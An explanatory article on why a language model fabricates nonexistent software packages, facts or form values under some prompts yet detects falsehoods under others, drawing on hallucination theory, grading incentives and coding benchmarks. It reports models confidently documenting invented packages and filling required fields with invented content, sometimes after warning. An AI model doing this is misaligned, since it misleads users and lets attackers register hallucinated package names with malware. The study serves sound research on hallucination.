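# Why the same language model fabricates under one prompt and detects fabrication under another

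## What it means for one model to fabricate and to detect

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to text. Their replies are usually fluent but sometimes false. A model may cite a court case that never existed or describe a product that nobody makes. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Given a slightly different request, the same model may correctly point out that a name contains a typo or that a question makes no sense.

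JavaScript programming supplies a clear case. Programmers share reusable code in packages, which they download from a public registry called npm. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, to load some settings with the npm package dotenv-vault-lite. No such package exists. The model produced an install command, a usage example, a set of configuration options and a security tip. When the researchers instead misspelled the name of a real package, the 17 models in their study mostly recovered the real one. They fabricated on 14% of the misspelled names, against 94% of the invented npm names. (Both figures pool all 17 models, so neither is DeepSeek-V3.2's own.)

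When a model invents a package name, the harm can go beyond a failed installation, because an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malware. Newer commercial models also invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports 104 names invented by all five frontier models it covers.

### How a model produces a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks: a common word is often a single token, while a name like dotenv-vault-lite takes several. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has the logit *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

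*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

If only three tokens were possible, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The software that runs the model now picks one token. It can always take the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. In a random draw, a setting called temperature controls how strongly the more probable tokens are favoured. The software adds the chosen token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats this until the reply ends.

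The model's output becomes its input. Once a reply contains an install command for dotenv-vault-lite, the model is continuing a text in which somebody installs that package, and most such texts give a usage example next. Unless a developer attaches a search tool or a registry check, the model can't look the package up in the npm registry and has only the text so far and its parameters to use.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to the probabilities the model has learned rather than to this token-by-token procedure. One can rewrite any probability distribution over whole texts as a series of next-word probabilities, and people also speak one word at a time.

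Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they adjust its parameters until it predicts the text of an enormous corpus well. This produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write another question, since exam papers look like that. During post-training, developers train the base model further to behave as an assistant, which means answering questions, following instructions and sometimes declining to. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often also want post-training to reduce hallucination.

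A language model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed after training, and "the same model" here means the same weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same weights when one user requests dotenv-vault-lite and when another user sends a request with a typo in it. Only the input differs, along with any random choices the software makes when sampling. The puzzle is how one set of weights produces both fabrication and detection. It is less puzzling that a large model catches a falsehood that a small one misses, or that an assistant behaves differently from its base model, because the weights differ in those cases. With commercial services, it is harder to establish that the model is the same, since a company can change the weights or the hidden instructions without changing the product name.

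### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Wider definitions are common. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) also includes text that contradicts itself.

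A hallucination here is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support in its input or in the world. Readers can identify some hallucinations from the input alone. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it output 2 or 3, although there is only one. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a thing or its details, such as a package, a court case or the contents of an image. Many hallucinations invent nothing. A model that gives the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, instead of the polar bear, is wrong but has named a real animal.

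With packages, it also matters who introduces the false name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates induced hallucination, where a user names a nonexistent package and the model writes code for it, from natural hallucination, where the model supplies the name itself. The dotenv-vault-lite request is the induced kind. It contains a false premise (an untrue assumption built into the request), which the model can object to.

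Detection is output that identifies something in the request or in an answer as false, missing or nonexistent. Abstention is declining to give a substantive answer, because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. The two often occur together, but a model that replies "I don't know" abstains without detecting anything. A model can also detect a falsehood and still help the user, as in "that package does not exist, use dotenv instead." Silently correcting a misspelled package name produces good code but does not count as detection.

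Hedged compliance, where a reply warns that a package may not exist and then documents it anyway, is hard to classify because the reply contains both detection and fabrication. Researchers disagree about how to score it. Dasu and colleagues count it as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues classify low-confidence answers, such as "I am not sure but maybe", as expressed uncertainty, which they do not count as hallucination. Kim's rule is reasonable for trivia, since the hedge prompts the reader to check, but Dasu's stricter rule seems better for code, because an install command still runs with a warning above it.

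### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model that answers wrongly may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test to distinguish these cases, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage, cut off just before the key name or date, and checked whether it could supply the missing item. To test knowledge, they asked four plain questions about the same fact, two in each direction, such as what a band did and which band did it. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it got all four right more than half the time.

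GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly. So for these models and this material, much of what looks like ignorance is a failure of recall.

Kim and colleagues use a simpler test. They reword a question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings, all without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they treat the knowledge as accessible. Barring luck, one right answer is enough to show access. But they acknowledge that no number of wrong answers can rule it out, because another rewording might have worked. Their figure for inaccessible knowledge is therefore an upper bound.

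Neither test transfers neatly to dotenv-vault-lite. Both use questions that have a right answer for the model to recall, and Wikipedia is one of the most likely places for a model to have encountered a fact in training. With an invented package, there is nothing to recall. The model would need some information about which names are not on npm, and hardly any document lists packages that don't exist. The 95–98% figure is therefore not evidence that frontier models "really know" a fake package is fake.

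### Four kinds of inconsistency

Calling a model inconsistent about the truth can mean at least four things, and an experiment that shows one of them may provide no evidence about the others.

A model can detect one kind of falsehood and miss another. In the package study, the same 17 models usually detected a misspelled name but almost never an invented npm package.

The same model can also answer a question differently when the rest of the prompt changes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for the national animal of Greenland, and it answered "Polar bear". When the prompt began with an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered the same question with "Arctic fox". The two prompts also had different worked examples, so the instruction may not be the only cause of the error.

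Sometimes a model's answers vary from sample to sample even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, so variation between samples does not mean that one of them is right.

Lastly, a model can fabricate when it answers a question but detect fabrications when asked to check for them. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected real and invented package names from code that four models had written, and asked each model whether each name was a valid Python package. Three of the models classified names from their own code with more than 75% accuracy, while CodeLlama labelled most names valid. These models are old, but recent ones show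 a related gap. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse when a question reversed the direction of the source text, but that this disadvantage disappeared when they only had to recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice list.

### Why a single hallucination rate hides all four

A hallucination rate is the share of replies that count as hallucinations. Dasu and colleagues report an overall rate of 54% on requests that no correct code could satisfy. That is a fair summary of their benchmark, but it doesn't describe the results for either the typos or the invented npm packages, and a different mix of prompts would have changed it substantially.

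Averaging over wordings and formats is misleading in the same way. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave GPT-5.5 social-media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text, and asked how people were reacting. Any description of the reaction had to be invented. GPT-5.5 invented one in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, in none when it filled in a form that offered "insufficient evidence" as an option, and in 100% when the form required a value. The mean is 34%, a rate that GPT-5.5 showed in none of the formats. Usman ran only 40 trials per format, but a jump from 2% to 100% is unlikely to be noise, and a similar jump appeared with support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. With those tickets, GPT-5.5 invented nothing in prose or with the "insufficient evidence" option, but invented something in all 20 trials when the form required a value.

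Two models can both have a fabrication rate of 50% when one fabricates every time on half of the prompts and the other fabricates half of the time on every prompt. Asking the same question twice would often expose the second model's fabrications but never the first's. Real models mix the two patterns. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and repeated each one ten times. 43% of the invented names came back in all ten repeats, and 39% did not come back in any of the ten. The fabrication rate doesn't measure checking, because it counts only answers.

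Accuracy scores can also hide a reduction in confident errors. Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had got wrong, and measured the share that the models still answered confidently and incorrectly under every condition tried. Adding an instruction that invited "I don't know" reduced that share from 36% to 4%. The share on which a model never found the right answer but expressed uncertainty at least once rose from 2% to 32%. This is a large improvement for users, since a reply that admits doubt is a cue to look the answer up, but the score on a benchmark that gives points only for correct answers would hardly change.

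Counting abstentions instead does not solve the problem. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to rate a patient's pain from a transcript with no information about pain. The abstention rate varied substantially with the prompt's wording and did not separate hesitant guesses from confident inventions. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B consistently fabricated scores with confidence, and cooperative prompts alone did not reveal this behavior.

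## Theoretical reasons why a model can produce a claim it would judge false

A model can give an answer and then reject it without any contradiction in what it has learned. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to one date as somebody's birthday and at most 20% to any other date. The 30% date is the best answer when a user asks for the birthday, but if the user then asks whether that date is right, the best answer is no, because the model gives it a 70% chance of being wrong.

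*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) treats this more generally. It separates a model's beliefs about which candidate answers are correct from the policy that selects an answer given those beliefs. If the policy changes, the output can change while the beliefs stay the same. For instance, the paper defines a policy for prompts that ask for an incorrect answer. This policy never selects an answer that the model believes to be correct.

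We still have to explain why models have so many low-confidence answers and why they output them when they could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues explain the first with a theorem about pretraining and the second with an argument about grading. A rival account is based on the kind of text a prompt calls for.

### From generating to judging

The theorem first appeared in the September 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Nature published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The main inequality is the same in both versions. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

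The proof divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. It assumes that the training data contain no errors, so any errors the model makes must come from somewhere else. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in *E*.

Kalai and colleagues then construct a classification test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in the training distribution. The other half are errors, all equally likely. To use the language model as a classifier, one computes the probability it gives to each text and compares this with 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. A text above the threshold counts as valid and any other text counts as an error. Nobody asks the model a question at any point. If err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of test items that this procedure gets wrong, then

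err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The term |*V*|/|*E*|, the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

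The factor of 2 comes from the proof, which treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is a false text above the threshold. Each such text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, over twice as much. The second is a true text below the threshold. The model's total probability for everything below the threshold must match that of the training distribution to within *δ*. But the model gives each true text there a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so those texts get at most |*V*|/|*E*| in total, and the rest has to go to false texts.

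For example, suppose there are ten people, each with one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes 10 valid statements and 3,640 errors. The training distribution gives each true statement a probability of 0.1. A model has learned eight of the birthdays and also gives each of those a probability of 0.1. It has not learned the other two, so for each of those two people it spreads a probability of 0.1 evenly over 365 dates, which is 1/3,650 per date.

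The threshold is 1/3,640, just above 1/3,650. The classifier therefore accepts the eight birthdays the model has learned and rejects everything else, including two true statements. Those two make up 10% of the test, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 0.1. The accepted statements have a total probability of 0.8 in both the model and the training distribution, so *δ* is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.1 − 10/3,640, or about 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

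In this example, the classifier rejects every statement the model can generate about the two unknown people, and it is right about 728 of the 730. The fabrications and the judgment that they are probably false come from the same probabilities. When the model has to name a date, it names one that it gives only a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

Suppose instead that the model has learned a wrong date for each of the two people, perhaps from confusing them with namesakes, and assigns the full probability of 0.1 to that date. Its error rate is still about 20%, but the classifier now accepts the false dates. So the classifier detects errors when the model spreads the probability over many dates, but not when it concentrates the probability on one wrong date. The bound is also uninformative for this second model, because a *δ* of 0.2 reduces it to about zero.

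Pretraining should make *δ* small. It minimises a loss that grows when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually came next. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling so that the total is 1. They show that *δ* is the rate at which the loss changes as that factor moves away from 1. If *δ* were not zero, a slight adjustment to the factor would reduce the loss, and training should make that adjustment. The argument does not cover post-training, which can undo calibration.

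"Calibration" here refers to the probabilities a model assigns to texts. A model that replied "I don't know" about every obscure birthday would be badly calibrated in this sense if the training data usually gave a date, though it could still be honest about its confidence. This is why the Nature version says that aligned models should be poorly calibrated.

### Facts that appear once in training

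The model in the example lacked two birthdays. To estimate how much a real model lacks, Kalai and colleagues extend a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. That result uses a statistical method from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new by taking the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear in the log only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

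Facts work the same way. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appeared in training. The model doesn't necessarily get the facts it saw once wrong, since it may well have memorised them.

The 20% is an approximation for very large samples. For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

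err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by *N*, the number of training examples, and min|*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With sr at 0.2, 364 wrong dates per question and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated algorithm can reduce its error rate to roughly sr, so with enough data the bound is close to the best a calibrated model can do.

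The theorem fits some observations, such as how rarely models get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in training data. It fits less well with references to books and articles, which models often fabricate even though real publications tend to appear repeatedly, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result is a lower bound, so other causes can add errors, and they suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This reply is fair, but it limits what the seen-once argument explains. Real software packages and court cases are also more like publications than like birthdays from obituaries in how often they appear.

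The bound also gives no figure for a request about an invented package such as dotenv-vault-lite. The version of the theorem with prompts assumes test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say error rates may be even higher when it does not hold. They list unfamiliar kinds of question as a separate source of error.

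### What the bound does not show

The theorem's classifier is a calculation that someone performs on the model's probabilities. When a user asks whether a package exists, the model instead generates a new reply, which can be as wrong as the first. The theorem's result that generating is harder than judging therefore doesn't imply that a model prompted to act as judge will catch its own fabrications.

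If the misclassification rate is high and the other terms are small, the inequality implies a high error rate in generation. It does not guarantee that a model with a low misclassification rate will judge claims accurately when prompted. The test also uses random errors, whereas a model checking its own answer faces the particular error it found most plausible.

Not all published comparisons find that models are better at checking claims than at generating them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work by Song and colleagues that found no gap between generating and checking for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. It also cites West and colleagues, who documented cases where models generated better than they checked, though on a different kind of task.

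*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) instead attributes hallucination to limited memory. It relates the problem to filters, compact data structures that record the members of a set and sometimes wrongly report that an outsider belongs. If a model accepts a false fact in this way, asking it to check should not help much, because the check relies on the same faulty record. On this theory, a model should often fail to detect the same false claims it fabricates, unlike in the birthday example, where the model could detect them.

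Researchers also dispute whether hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) summarises work that uses computability theory to argue that no computable model can verify every truth. Kalai and colleagues answer that a model does not have to, because it can abstain. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

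Such a system would not be much use, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* makes the more practical objection that abstaining means losing many correct answers when confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. A model that is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no indication of which answers to withhold. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate, reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The data were simulated to match a published calibration curve, so the exact figure should not carry much weight. The general point still seems right, and Kalai and colleagues' reply that a model that never hallucinates is possible does not address it, because developers also want the model to answer questions.

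### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about the two missing birthdays, but Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right, however small. This also applies to models with search tools when the search doesn't settle the question.

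They propose a penalty for wrong answers. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's confidence is *q*, the expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model with confidence 0.3 expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 and should abstain. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2.)

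| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.3 | Expected score at confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Under ordinary grading, a model in the five-date example that gives the 30% date and then rejects it when asked to check has made the best choice both times.

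Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. A model may therefore score higher on WildBench by making something up than by abstaining.

Accuracy scores can hide how often a model is wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and its GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. It gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions, and only about six of those were right.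 GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, and ordinary accuracy grading penalised it for doing so.

A benchmark score does not itself change a model's weights, which leaves a gap in the argument. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the incentive affects models indirectly. In their experiment, four frontier models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised the score with a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change.

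*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route through the reward model, a second model that developers often use in training to predict which replies human raters will prefer. If raters prefer confident, fluent answers, training will reward a plausible fabrication over an admission of ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning reduced wrong answers, and that moderate credit did so without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but not that benchmark scoring caused the fabrications of today's commercial models.

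### Whether models follow a stated threshold

If models weighed their confidence against the penalty for an error, stating the penalty in the prompt should change when they abstain. In the Nature experiments, the four frontier models mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

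Smaller models do much worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" increased the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

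To test whether these models simply lacked a usable estimate of their own confidence, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. Even with that number, the models hardly used the threshold. They scored an average of 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. These are small models, and the frontier results suggest that larger ones do better. Still, a high abstention rate under a stated penalty is weak evidence that a model took the penalty into account, since one line about the form of the reply can affect abstention far more than the penalty does.

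Kalai and colleagues also concede that their proposal is limited because users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A programmer who asks for installation instructions does not say how bad a fabricated package would be, so the model has to infer the stakes from the request, if it takes them into account at all.

### The role-play account

A prompt also indicates what kind of text should come next and who is writing it. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chat assistant is best understood as a character that the model plays, continuing the conversation as that character plausibly would. The paper uses the game of twenty questions as an example. An honest human player chooses an object at the start, but a model may not have chosen one. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that also fits all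 its earlier answers.

On this account, a request for documentation and a request for review can produce opposite claims about the same package. Installation guides are nearly always about packages that exist, so an install command is a likely continuation. Code reviewers look for faults, so "this package does not exist" is far more likely in a review. In the validator paper's terms, the prompt changes the policy, and it can do so without changing what the model has learned about the package.

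In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns to group the writers of its training text by shared features, and that one of these groups tends to be truthful. If so, training a model to answer truthfully on some topics should also make it more truthful on unrelated ones, and they found that it did. Stored facts alone cannot easily explain this result. A general habit of caution learned from the training could explain it more easily, and would not require any persona.

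The main objection to the role-play account is that it can explain almost any result after the event, since we can describe a model that fabricates as playing a confident expert and one that objects as playing a sceptic. In the Greenland example, an instruction to be meticulous should have led the model to play a careful writer, yet Llama-3.1-8B's answer got worse. If the instruction was the cause, the grading account has just as much trouble explaining the result, because a demand for accuracy should make a wrong answer seem likely to be penalised more heavily. To be useful, the role-play account has to predict which wording will produce more fabrication.

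### Observations that would favour each account

The seen-once argument predicts that a pretrained model will make more errors about facts that appear less often in its training data. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports this prediction. The argument doesn't explain why one wording of a question would produce more errors than another, because the theorem gives an average over prompts.

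The grading account predicts that a model will abstain more when training rewards abstention and, if it has learned to take penalties into account, when the prompt states a higher penalty. The evidence so far supports the prediction about rewards. The evidence on stated penalties is mixed for frontier models and unfavourable for small ones. If a model's behaviour did not change with the penalty but did change when the request looked like a different kind of document, that would support the role-play account. Moon's results point in this direction, but they involve an instruction about the form of the reply, which is very different from a change of speaker or genre.

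Some results do not distinguish between the accounts. For example, GPT-5.5 invented values when a form required them. A model trying to score well and a model imitating completed forms would both fill in the field, because the form does not allow them to abstain.

A better test would use the same package name in a request for documentation and a request for review, with the same stated penalty for errors and the same permission to answer "I don't know". It would include invented packages as well as real ones that are common or rare in training data. The results would favour the statistical account if fabrication varied with the package's frequency and hardly at all with the type of request. A large difference between requests for the same name would favour the role-play account. The two accounts are compatible, and a model could easily show both effects, with rare names giving it more to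 fabricate and the type of request determining how often it does.

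## Experiments with planted falsehoods

To score a reply as a fabrication, researchers have to know that the thing it describes doesn't exist. They can make sure of this by inventing a package, a medical term or a historical event, checking that nothing goes by that name, and asking a model about it. Any specific detail in the reply is then made up. Most of these experiments compare different types of falsehood, so they are better at showing which fakes models catch than why.

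### Coding requests that no code can satisfy

The request for dotenv-vault-lite belongs to a benchmark of 270 programming requests in six languages, which Dasu and colleagues wrote by hand. They designed 118 to be impossible in theory. One asks for code that exactly counts the distinct items in a stream of any length using a fixed amount of memory. Most of the others refer to something that does not exist, such as a package, a compiler option or a language feature. A smaller group contains misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong programming language, and familiar problems altered so that the textbook answer is wrong. The requests in this group are less clearly impossible to satisfy, since a model can correct a misspelled name and write working code.

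Another 91 requests are controls. Each is an impossible request changed slightly to make it possible, for example by replacing the invented package with a real one. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The researchers put all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models range from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered each request once at temperature 0, except MiniMax-M2.7, which ran at temperature 1 because it never stopped reasoning at 0.

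Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, labelled each reply to an impossible request as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. Pointing out the problem counted as a refusal, and quietly fixing a misspelled name counted as a correct answer. The judge also received a one-sentence note explaining why the request was impossible. One of the researchers labelled 138 replies by hand and agreed with the judge on 94%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researcher reviewed every disagreement before finalising the human labels.

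Of the replies to the impossible requests, 54% were hallucinations, 31% were refusals, and 15% were correct answers that did not refuse. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 23%, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, at 90%.

On the controls, the models wrongly refused in only one of 1,547 replies, so when they refused an impossible request, they were almost certainly reacting to something in it. The controls can't show what that was, because they don't test whether a model would also reject a real package that it had rarely seen in training.

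Models also fabricated in 5% of replies to the controls. MiniMax-M3, for example, invented Java standard library methods for a task that real methods could have handled. Models that fabricated more on the impossible requests also tended to fabricate more on the controls (correlation 0.64), so the benchmark seems to measure something more general than how models handle trick questions.

### Which falsehoods models catch

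The 94% fabrication rate on invented npm packages is the highest of any category. Ten of the twelve npm requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Other software ecosystems had lower rates:

| What the request planted | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Crate (Rust package) | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
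| Python module | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Dasu and colleagues don't explain this order. One possibility is that models can sometimes tell when a Java API is invented because Java's standard library is fixed and heavily documented. The npm registry is harder to know in this way because anyone can add a package to it. Python doesn't fit this explanation well, since anyone can publish Python packages too. Each category contains only 6 to 20 requests, so small differences between categories mean little, but the gap between npm and Java is very large.

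The 14% fabrication rate on misspelled names doesn't mean that models detected the other 86%, because answers that correct the name without mentioning the error also count as correct. A model may have read the typo as the real name without detecting an error. A misspelled name also gives the model a similar real package to use instead, in a way that dotenv-vault-lite does not.

Larger models did better, but how much better depended on the type of falsehood:

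| Model size | Models | Impossible in theory | Nonexistent packages and features | npm packages and Rust crates only | Typos, wrong language, twists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% | 34% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% | 10% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% | 13% |

Across the 17 models, the correlation between size and hallucination was −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities and −0.47 for nonexistent packages and features. The second correlation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), so it is unclear whether larger models do any better with nonexistent packages and features.

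The larger models also differ from the smaller ones in ways other than size. The four smallest date from 2023 and 2024, while the five largest date from 2025 and 2026. The researchers also compressed the weights of every model with up to 32 billion parameters, which can make a model worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are a better comparison, since the 20B and 120B versions share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and about as often on invented entities (80% against 79%).

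DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, fabricated on all 22 requests for invented npm packages and crates. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 50%. It is a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and on 28 of the 361 requests it used its whole budget of 16,384 tokens without answering. Eight of these were solvable controls. With eight times the budget, it finished 23 of the 28.

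Reasoning before answering doesn't by itself explain MiniMax-M3's result. MiniMax-M2.7 also reasons first, but it hallucinated on 51% of the impossible requests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, another reasoning model, hallucinated on 68%, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size and doesn't reason first.

### Routine work and open questions

Dasu and colleagues also varied the framing by giving each request one of ten wordings, which presented the task as a colleague's question, a documentation job or something else a developer might type.

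| Wording | Requests | Hallucination rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short example" | 23 | 0.64 | 0.52–0.76 |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to" | 26 | 0.63 | 0.51–0.75 |
| "Here's a task" | 31 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Bare instruction | 30 | 0.58 | 0.48–0.68 |
| "My tech lead asked me to" | 29 | 0.56 | 0.47–0.65 |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to" | 24 | 0.52 | 0.42–0.62 |
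| "Let's pair on this" | 24 | 0.50 | 0.38–0.62 |
| "How can I … ?" | 21 | 0.49 | 0.38–0.60 |
| "Quick question, how do I … ?" | 30 | 0.44 | 0.33–0.54 |
| "I'm learning … and want to" | 32 | 0.43 | 0.32–0.53 |

Models fabricated most when the request sounded like routine work that somebody had already approved, and least when it sounded like a question. Requests that mentioned a deadline or a boss's instructions fell in between, so social pressure doesn't seem to be the main factor. The fabrication rate was 21 points higher with the documentation wording than with the two wordings that produced the least fabrication (95% interval 8 to 34).

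This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each request had only one wording, so the 23 documentation requests may contain more convincing fakes than the 32 learner requests. The researchers got the same order after subtracting the average rate for each category of falsehood, which helps, but some invented names within a category may still be more convincing than others. The interval also compares the highest and lowest of ten rates. The published figures imply a standard error of about 5 points for each wording, so the ten rates would typically span about 16 points even if wording had no effect. The order makes sense, and the effect may well be real, but this experiment can't establish its size.

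*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) uses false statements from a multiple-choice exam benchmark and varies the source, presenting the same statement as something a user got from a textbook, a friend or the internet. The seven models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, objected less often when the source was a textbook than when it was a friend. So framing can affect detection when the content stays fixed, at least for ordinary factual errors.

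In the coding study, differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. Eleven requests fooled all 17 models and ten fooled none. A model's average score on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on which fakes the benchmark includes.

### Doubt followed by compliance

In the coding study, 66% of the hallucinations were confident fabrications with no warning. Another 19% were hedged compliance, in which the model gave a warning but produced the code anyway. Most of the rest solved a different task with no notice of the change.

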